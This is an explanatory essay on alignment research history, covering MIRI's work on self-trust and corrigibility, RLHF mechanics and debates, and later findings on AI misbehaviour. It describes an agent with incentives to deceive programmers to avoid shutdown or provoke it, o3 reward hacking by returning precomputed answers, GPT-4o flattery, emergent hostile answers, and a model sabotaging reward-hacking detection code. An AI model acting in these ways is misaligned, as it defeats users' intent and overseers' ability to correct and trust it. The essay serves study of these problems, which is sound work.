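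Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked whether a vision system trained by statistical methods would already make an AI unsafe. Yudkowsky said he could accept such a component in a Friendly AI, but he worried about components that directly decide how the AI modifies itself. He would have been content with a 99.999 per cent chance of success, but he doubted that statistical testing could establish even 90 per cent, because a superintelligent AI would operate in conditions that no test had sampled.

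### Why an AI cannot simply trust its successor

A self-modifying AI has to judge whether its next version will pursue the same goals. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that can approve successors built like themselves, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. They found that an agent that relies on proof faces a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

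Imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It could hand over to a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. The case for approving the successor seems simple:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved from T that the action is safe.
2. Anything that T proves is true.
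3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The AI can establish line 1 by reading the successor's program. It gets stuck at line 2, because it has to prove that line too, using only T.

To see why T is not enough, take the false statement 0 = 1. Line 2 implies that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since T can prove that 0 does not equal 1, proving this implication would amount to proving that T never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, extends the result to every statement φ:

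If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T already proves φ. If φ is "opening this valve is safe", the AI can trust its successor's proof of φ only if φ already follows from T. To approve the successor this way, the AI would have to prove in advance that every action the successor might take is safe, and then it would gain little from having a faster successor.

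Stronger axioms only postpone the problem. If an AI adds to T the axiom that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses plain T, but that successor cannot approve another like itself. An AI that starts with a hundred such axioms, each stating that everything provable in the system before it is true, can have a chain of a hundred successors, each with one axiom fewer than the last.

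Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle, but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle. Their extension to agents that reason with probabilities, as any practical AI must, was crude. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, but he did not prove that they can approve successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Yudkowsky had thought in 2004 that stability was relatively straightforward in theory, but twelve years after he and Herreshoff described the obstacle, researchers had basic results for idealised agents.

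### Why an AI might resist or provoke its own shutdown

If an AI preserves the wrong goals through every revision, its programmers need some way to correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates with such corrections. They examined the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button, whose programmers have written a possibly faulty goal for normal operation. They looked for a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome, that would satisfy five conditions:

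- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button or cause someone else to.
- Any subordinate or successor it builds also obeys the button.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to reward normal work while the button is unpressed, and to reward shutting down once someone has pressed it. The difficulty is choosing the size of the shutdown reward. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers are as likely as not to press the button. By giving up 1 unit of normal value, the agent can lower the probability that they press it to 0.1, perhaps by deceiving them, or raise it to 0.9, perhaps by alarming them. Its expected utility is then:

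| What the agent does | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the programmers alone | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Makes them less likely to press | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Makes them more likely to press | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

The agent gains by preventing shutdown if it values shutdown too little, and by provoking shutdown if it values it too much, in which case it may do something harmful so that its programmers press the button. In this example, the agent avoids manipulating its programmers only if shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25, and that range shrinks as manipulation becomes easier.

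Programmers can't choose a suitable reward once and leave it, because the value of continuing to work changes. An agent that wins a lottery suddenly has more to lose from a shutdown. Armstrong's technique of "utility indifference" deals with this by adding a correction to the shutdown reward:

Correction = expected normal utility if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown utility if someone does

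The correction makes the two cases equally valuable, so the agent won't give up anything to change the probability of a shutdown. But it also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery and could save a tiny amount of effort by leaving out the code that makes the machines obey the button. It will leave the code out, however much damage the machines might do after a shutdown.

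The correction can also reward the agent for causing a shutdown after bad news. Soares and colleagues imagined a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility without a press is 10, and the correction credits the agent with the same amount when the arm presses the button. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after bad news so that people shut it down.

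A different form of reasoning might remove the incentive to build the arm. The problem with the machinery is harder to solve, because the last two conditions conflict. An agent that pursues its normal goal exactly as if nobody will press the button has no reason to use resources to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues left the problem "wide-open", and noted that it is unclear even what "shut down" means for an AI halfway through constructing a building.

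They also considered the obvious stopgap of penalising the agent for deceiving its programmers or building successors without a button. The agent would still gain by deceiving them, so a capable one would search for kinds of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The objection applies most strongly to an AI clever enough to find the gaps, and a penalty might still restrain a weaker system for a while.

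### Reasoning before the proof is finished

An AI often has to act before it can work out everything that follows from what it knows. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help with this kind of uncertainty. If a mathematical statement is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so the rules of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of the statement as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that followed these rules perfectly would never be unsure about the 87,653rd digit of π.

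*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a belief of 50 per cent means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Roughly, the reasoner meets the standard if no efficiently computable trading strategy with a limit on its possible losses can make unlimited profits over time. "Efficiently computable" here means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

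If the reasoner keeps pricing a share in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as *n* grows, a trader can sell one share for each digit. The trader will have to pay out $1 on about one share in ten, so it makes an average of 20 cents a share, and its profits grow without limit. To satisfy the criterion, the reasoner has to lower its price towards 10 cents, which is the sensible estimate if nobody can calculate the digits quickly.

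Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion, and proved that any reasoner meeting it has many other properties people had wanted. Its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which is related to the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for an agent relying on proof.

"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next. Its guarantees mostly concern what happens eventually, with weak bounds on how long that takes. One theorem implies that the reasoner would still meet the paper's criterion if its prices were replaced with nonsense on any finite number of days. An AI that has to decide today whether to rewrite itself therefore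 has no guarantee that its current beliefs are sound, and a single bad rewrite may be fatal.

### The missing parts

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveyed the obstacles that remained. A real AI is part of the world it acts on, but standard theories treat an agent as separate from its environment, as if it were playing a video game. A real AI's model of the world has to fit inside a small part of that world, and the AI has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change or work against each other. Choosing is also puzzling, because if an agent knows its own program well enough to predict that it will turn left, it is unclear what it should mean by "what would happen if I turned right".

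The results can be compared with the parts of a full theory, together with two further requirements that MIRI's work brought out:

| Part of the theory | Results | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of values | An informal sketch, coherent extrapolated volition | A precise statement of the problem |
| Decision theory | Several candidate rules | A rule for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about |
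| Stability under self-modification | Partial results for proof-based agents, and basic ones for agents that maximise expected utility | Results for an AI that someone could build |
| Reasoning with limited computation | The logical induction criterion and an algorithm that meets it | Efficiency, and guarantees at a given time |
| Openness to correction | A precise account of why simple methods fail | A method that meets all five conditions |

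Value specification is the largest gap. MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, gave about five pages to reliable agent designs and two to value specification. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that finding an architecture that would reliably pursue the goals it was given offered the most questions researchers could already tackle. That was a reasonable way to begin, but it makes MIRI's pace on the architecture a poor guide to how long value specification would take.

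It is also unclear how much the results would help with today's AI. They mostly concern agents that act on proofs or maximise an explicit utility function, whereas companies train neural networks, whose goals, if they have any, nobody has written down. An AI trained this way might come to behave like the agents in the theorems as it grows more capable, but the theorems don't show whether or when that happens.

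### How MIRI changed course

MIRI expanded its technical work at first. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) called for more investment in the Friendly AI agenda and less in outreach. By 2017 MIRI was planning for a limited AI that could get humanity through the most dangerous period before anyone attempted a fully Friendly one. That year it began a new programme, alongside the existing one, to look for practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method of training neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their errors. MIRI kept most of this work private.

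In December 2020, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. He also thought they had been moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

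Soares's verdict applied to the programme begun in 2017, not to the research behind the published theorems. MIRI was still producing new theory in 2020. Scott Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had developed infra-Bayesianism, which deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be wrong. But MIRI said its leaders were pessimistic about most other people's alignment proposals too, so they had no obvious replacement.

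The larger change became public at the start of 2024. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that MIRI's top priority was now public communication and policy. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a long period. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the theory and included Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue its work independently.

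Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated it. After a little over a month without a job, he had not yet found funding. A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop sponsoring the research that a pause was supposed to make time for. This is a good objection, because a pause without further research only postpones the problem. MIRI could reply that theory is of little use unless the pause happens, and that its own effort would do more good if spent on bringing one about.

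### Foundational work in 2025 and 2026

MIRI has kept to its new course. Its December 2025 fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025) described plans for communication and for governance, including detailed work on how to halt the development of superintelligence. A March 2026 copy of MIRI's research page, kept by Longterm Wiki, puts technical governance first, meaning technical questions that bear on regulation and policy. Some theorists may remain, since a copy of the staff page from about the same time lists Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein, a co-author of the corrigibility paper, under "Research".

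Demski continued to work on the theory after leaving. In a 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport, he examined several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for all the situations it might meet instead of reconsidering its choice after each observation.

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021, starts instead from neural networks. Its researchers want explanations of a network's behaviour that are weaker than proofs but can still be checked by a computer. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, began with mathematicians' habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until they find a reason to think otherwise. It listed the properties a formal version of this reasoning should have and reported that no existing candidate had them all.

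In 2025 the center published a related conjecture. It is roughly that if a computer circuit has a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit, the property has a short explanation that a computer can verify. If similar explanations exist for neural networks, developers might be able to tell when a network behaves well for an unexpected reason. This would help people check an AI, but not decide what it should value.

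### Whether the problem was too hard or the staff too small

MIRI's early staffing and workshop attendance support the view that too few people worked on the theory. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports that the institute ended the year with five full-time staff, one of them a researcher. Its five workshops drew 35 researchers, but they were mostly under 30 and had published little. Still, the director judged that MIRI had produced about as much public research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous 12 years combined. Part of the increase came from a decision to publish, since he also thought Yudkowsky's private work in those earlier years had achieved far more than the institute and its workshops did in 2013.

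Money was a constraint for a time. The *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* said a tenfold increase in funding would let MIRI recruit significantly faster. By 2020 MIRI was spending more than $7.4 million a year, and *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* described its funding as good. The 2017 programme failed anyway, so lack of money is a poor explanation for its failure.

More recent donations are further evidence that the lack of a large theoretical programme at MIRI in 2026 reflects its judgement of what would be useful in the time available. MIRI raised $3.4 million in its December 2025 fundraiser, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported an offer of $2.9 million from one donor and a gift of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. MIRI had already chosen to focus on communication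 and governance by then.

An organization can have money and still lack enough suitable researchers. MIRI said in 2013 that good philosophical research was difficult to buy, and its secrecy after 2017 kept most outsiders from checking or adding to its new work. Its history therefore doesn't show what several hundred researchers could achieve if they shared their results, and no one has tried this.

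Some parts of the problem are harder than others. Philosophers and mathematicians had been discussing uncertainty about logic since at least 1950, and five researchers made a substantial advance in 2016. More people might well have produced more advances of that kind. Extra staff would help less with corrigibility as Soares and colleagues formulated it, because two of their conditions conflict and someone has to find a better formulation first.

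Specifying the values is harder still. Nobody has yet stated the problem precisely enough to divide it among a large team, or for AI systems that write mathematics to solve it by proving theorems. A shortage of researchers plausibly explains the slow progress on the mathematical parts, but the lack of a specification of values seems to result more from the problem's difficulty. This conclusion is tentative, because MIRI gave the values much less attention than the mathematical parts.

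In the calculation based on Fox and Sotala's figures, the theory had a 10 per cent chance of arriving in time, and a 50 per cent chance of being finished later if a stopgap worked. MIRI's experience suggests that both figures are too high. If the theory instead has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in time and a 10 per cent chance of being finished in the extra time, a stopgap with a 16 per cent chance of working raises the overall chance of lasting safety from 2 per cent to about 3.6 per cent. That is nearly double, but still very low. To do much better, a stopgap would have to last long enough for people to solve problems they can't yet state, and MIRI proposes halting AI development for that long.

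## Training AI systems on human feedback

While MIRI was proving theorems about idealised agents, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stopgap that trains neural networks to produce outputs people prefer. Companies adopted it widely without a theory of what an AI should value or why its values would last.

### The case for making existing methods safe

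In November 2016 Paul Christiano asked what would happen if people built "prosaic" AGI, meaning an AI that can replicate human behaviour but was built without any fundamentally new discovery about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10 per cent and thought prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

His example of the danger was an organisation run by an AI that learns by trial and error to maximise profit. Such an AI might sell cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate people and influence governments, and nobody knew how to program it to serve its shareholders' real interests. Companies could agree to restrict these systems, but any company that broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage.

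Christiano thought researchers could start at once, because the details still unknown mattered little to the alignment proposals of the time. Even if the right approach depended entirely on one unknown detail, knowing it would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the likeliest possibility. If researchers' best guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right, they lose at most a factor of four by acting on it now. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work might be worth ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, and thought prosaic AGI was more likely in that case.

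Some researchers at MIRI believed that nobody could align such an AI. Christiano replied that they would have to rule out every possible solution to be confident of this, and that no argument came close to doing so. If they were right, strong evidence would still be valuable, because developers would know that they couldn't catch up on safety later and would have to rely on agreements with one another.

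In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) did not expect simple human-feedback training to be enough and gave two reasons why it might fail. People find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions, and an AI might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to respond. He had worked on the simple version because more ambitious methods needed the same machinery, and most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought learning from expensive human judgements was impractical.

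### From comparisons to a trained model

The idea is older than modern chatbots. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* traces it to a 2008 system called TAMER, which learned from people's scores of its actions, and dates its first use on language models to 2019. The version that became standard is the one that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. It has three steps:

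1. *Demonstrations.* Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the researchers train the model to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors.
2. *Comparisons.* For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors rank between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs. The researchers use these to train a reward model, a second neural network that gives each answer a score.
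3. *Reinforcement learning.* The model answers another 31,000 prompts and the reward model scores its answers. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.

The reward model's scores have no natural unit. They get their meaning from a formula that turns the scores *r* of two answers, A and B, into a prediction about which one a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

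If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A with probability 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of −log P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the person's actual choice. In this example, −log P is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Chess ratings work similarly, because the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

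In the third step, the algorithm tries to maximise the average of:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer, π is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability that it would have given it before the third step. The second term penalizes moving away from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues also rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text well, so that it would not lose other skills.

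The penalty is needed because the reward model makes mistakes. Suppose a model gives an accurate answer with probability 0.9 and a flattering but wrong one with probability 0.1, and the reward model mistakenly scores the accurate answer 1 and the flattering one 2. The algorithm does best by multiplying each original probability by e^(*r*/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, the accurate answer gets 0.9 × e¹ = 2.45 and the flattering one 0.1 × e² = 0.74, so the flattering answer's probability rises to 0.74 / 3.19, or 0.23.

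| Strength of the penalty (β) | Probability of the flattering answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 1.00 |

A strong penalty limits the damage from wrong scores, but it limits real improvements from correct scores just as much, because the algorithm can't distinguish between the two at any value of β.

### The experiments of 2017 and 2022

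*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) first showed that training on human feedback was practical with modern neural networks. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one in which the AI behaved better. On eight simulated robotics tasks, AI systems trained with 700 comparisons and no access to the task's true score did nearly as well as systems trained on that score.

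Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The AI never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of AI trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. With 900 comparisons, the researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips in less than an hour. It is hard to write a scoring rule for that task. For a typical Atari run, they estimated that the human labour would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage and the computing about $25.

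When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the AI sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless repetitive rallies. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the AI changes. As a stopgap, the method therefore depends on people having time to notice and judge new behaviour.

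InstructGPT applied the method to a commercial language model. People preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's.

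The safety tax, meaning the extra resources needed to build the safer system, was low. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The new training reduced performance on some standard language tests, but mixing ordinary text into the training recovered most of the loss.

However, Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the preferences of their contractors, who worked from OpenAI's instructions and agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group with about 70 per cent accuracy. During training, the contractors put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm, and the model usually followed harmful instructions. When asked for toxic text, the model produced more of it than GPT-3 did.

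InstructGPT also learned to hedge when it should have corrected the user. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that experts had several theories. The researchers suspected that it hedged so much because they had told contractors to reward humility, and that it accepted false premises because few training prompts contained any. This is a mild version of Yudkowsky's smiley-face problem, since the model learned the cautious wording of a good answer without the careful judgment that wording was supposed to indicate.

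Human-feedback training uses a sample of people's judgements in place of the specification of values that a full theory of Friendly AI would provide. It does not address whether an AI's goals would survive self-modification.

### Whether it hastened the race

Safety research on training AI systems with human feedback led to a product that customers liked, which critics consider a problem. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argued that practical alignment work speeds up AI development by making AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, added that even if a very capable AI stays under control, such work does nothing about the dangerous technologies it could help people discover.

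Christiano considered this charge in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thought RLHF still mattered little commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it as it became more important. He also thought that holding it back would make people underestimate AI for longer and make progress more abrupt once they realised their mistake. In a footnote he added later, he made a "wild" guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during that period.

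Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

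Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once they stated their assumptions. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, but they still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
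|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | a few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The extra investment and competition caused by ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

All these figures are guesses, and the last two cover everything that made ChatGPT successful, not just RLHF. Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI and partly because he feared a race between Google and Microsoft.

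The participants looked for evidence in two comparisons, but neither is conclusive. One compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate answers people had rated highly, with text-davinci-003, which was trained against a reward model. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them. But text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison shows the effect of the reinforcement-learning step, not of human feedback as a whole.

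The other comparison was with Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Habryka thought it was too unreliable to be a viable product and took it as a sign of what happens without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was an outsider's guess. Another participant pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not, which suggested that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

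Ouyang and colleagues' results give some support to each side. They found that training on human feedback made language models more useful to OpenAI's customers than a hundredfold increase in size did, so it is hard to argue that the full method was commercially unimportant. But training on demonstrations alone, without a reward model, produced part of the improvement. It is well established that the method made AI more useful at low cost, but nobody has measured how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of it.

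Christiano thought the best argument against his early work was that it had little benefit at the time. He had hoped it would quickly lead to better methods, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. These methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited. He also thought safety-minded people had probably done more to speed up AI by helping to train language models than by developing RLHF.

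Even 16 weeks is a modest loss in a takeoff that lasts for years, if the method makes AI systems safer. Christiano also considered the objection that RLHF hides problems by teaching a model to avoid whatever looks bad to its evaluators. He replied that developers would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder fixes, and that researchers could still study models trained without it.

### Flattery, cheating and broad misbehaviour

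The reward model's weakness was well known by 2024. Willison (2024) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called the reward model a "vibe check" and warned that a language model learns to game it if training goes on too long. Developers have since encountered this problem in a very widely used product.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which made the model flatter users and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Trials with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

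Users noticed the failure almost immediately after the public release, and within days OpenAI had begun fixing it by restoring the previous version. According to Willison's (2025) summary of OpenAI's account, the company would announce even subtle updates in future and treat problems with a model's behaviour as seriously as other safety issues.

Companies now also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that has to pass tests. This avoids the problem of pleasing human raters, but a model can still "reward hack", or get a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had done this in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1 per cent at a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

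In one of these tasks, METR asked o3 to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that instead of doing the work. METR later asked it ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and each time it answered no. So o3 could tell what people intended but did not act on it. Commenters in the 2013 discussion had described this gap between knowing what people want and wanting to do it.

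Training on a narrow task can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or AI. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the new model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave almost none.

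In a control experiment, the researchers trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, so the first model seems to have learned something general about what kind of assistant it was, not just a bad programming habit. The researchers chose the questions behind the 20 per cent figure because they drew out the effect, so the figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary conversations.

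This failure was easy to correct once people knew about it. OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove the hostile answers from a model like this. But a little training can also remove good behaviour. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus. This kind of stopgap does not protect against anyone who can retrain the model.

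### When the correction hides the problem

In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on reward hacking and broad misbehaviour. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating. One trick was to make the program exit early so that the tests counted it as a success.

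Around the time the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code about 12 per cent of the time. This is a serious result for stopgaps because the model was trying to weaken a tool people would use to find the fault. Because the researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, the experiment shows that this can happen but does not establish how often it does.

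The researchers then applied ordinary human-feedback training, using prompts that resembled conversations. The model behaved well in similar tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks. If Anthropic had tested it only in conversation, the training would have appeared to succeed. Christiano's critics had worried about this. His reply is only partly reassuring, because researchers who can still study untrained models may not realise that a trained one needs studying.

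The researchers got better results when they instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, presumably because it no longer learned to connect cheating with being a bad assistant.

So far, people have had time to find these failures and repair at least some of them, as those who argue for stopgaps in a slow takeoff predict. But each repair has addressed a specific fault. The method works best when people can see what a model has done and judge it correctly. As models take on longer tasks that fewer people can check, developers need other ways to tell whether the training has worked, or limits on what a model can do if it has not.

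## AI systems limited by design

Some stopgaps restrict the AI itself, unlike human-feedback training, which tries to change what a model does without restricting what it could do. Designers limit the AI's tasks, the ways it can affect the world, or how hard it searches for the best means to an end. Some also confine the AI, but the design is supposed to provide the main protection.

A limited AI should need less theory than a fully Friendly one. An AI that only translates documents, for example, doesn't need a complete account of human values. The difficulty is leaving out enough of the theory to make the problem manageable while keeping the AI useful enough for people to choose it.

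### Tools that only give advice

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute to donors. He thought that even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a proof that an AI was Friendly, switching the AI on would end in disaster more than 90 per cent of the time, because nobody could have tested the theory first.

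Karnofsky wanted people to build AI as a tool, like Google Maps. A tool and an agent both start by working out which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows it to the user, along with its likely results and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the code for carrying out the action. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, because it would have no aim of its own. He also thought that a sufficiently intelligent tool could help so much with Friendliness that it would make earlier work on the theory unnecessary.

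Tool AI leaves out the specification of values because the user judges each plan. Karnofsky thought it also didn't need stability under self-modification, since people could run a self-improvement process for a set number of rounds and get a new tool at the end.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a tool AI would need most of the same theory as Friendly AI. People can judge a route on a map, but if a more intelligent tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, nobody could verify by reading the sequence that it would work. Designers might then tell the tool to prefer plans that people understand, but this makes the user's reaction part of what the tool optimises.

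Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a forum commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that death is near and certain. The patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. He added that if designers score the tool on results instead of accuracy, it may give false information that leads people towards a result it scores highly.

Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that never modifies itself would avoid one part of the problem, but he doubted that anyone could build a superhuman planner that way. Mathematicians and programmers took 30 years to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. An AI that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. He also admitted that he had made little progress in saying exactly how much safety it adds to have a human approve each plan.

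### Separate AI services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) extended the idea of tools to the whole AI industry. He expected companies to build many AI services, each with a limited job, which together could do anything a single general AI could. His example is a translation system that might know more history and chemistry than any person, but whose job ends when it has translated the text. If developers train it for both quality and efficiency, it will spend its computing power on translating.

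In Drexler's proposal, some AI services would design, test and monitor new ones. Developers would use better tools to build stable products, so AI could improve very quickly without any system rewriting itself, and they could test each product before releasing it. Nobody would need to write a single goal for all the services or prove that the goal survives self-modification. Drexler suggested training models on sources such as news, law, fiction and philosophy to predict what people would approve of, as a guide to what they want.

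Drexler's answer to the example of the patient was that designers can score a plan by the results it would have if someone carried it out, ignoring whether the advice makes anyone do so. Manipulating the user then doesn't improve the tool's score. This answers the worry about manipulation well, but it doesn't help a user who can't tell whether the plan would work.

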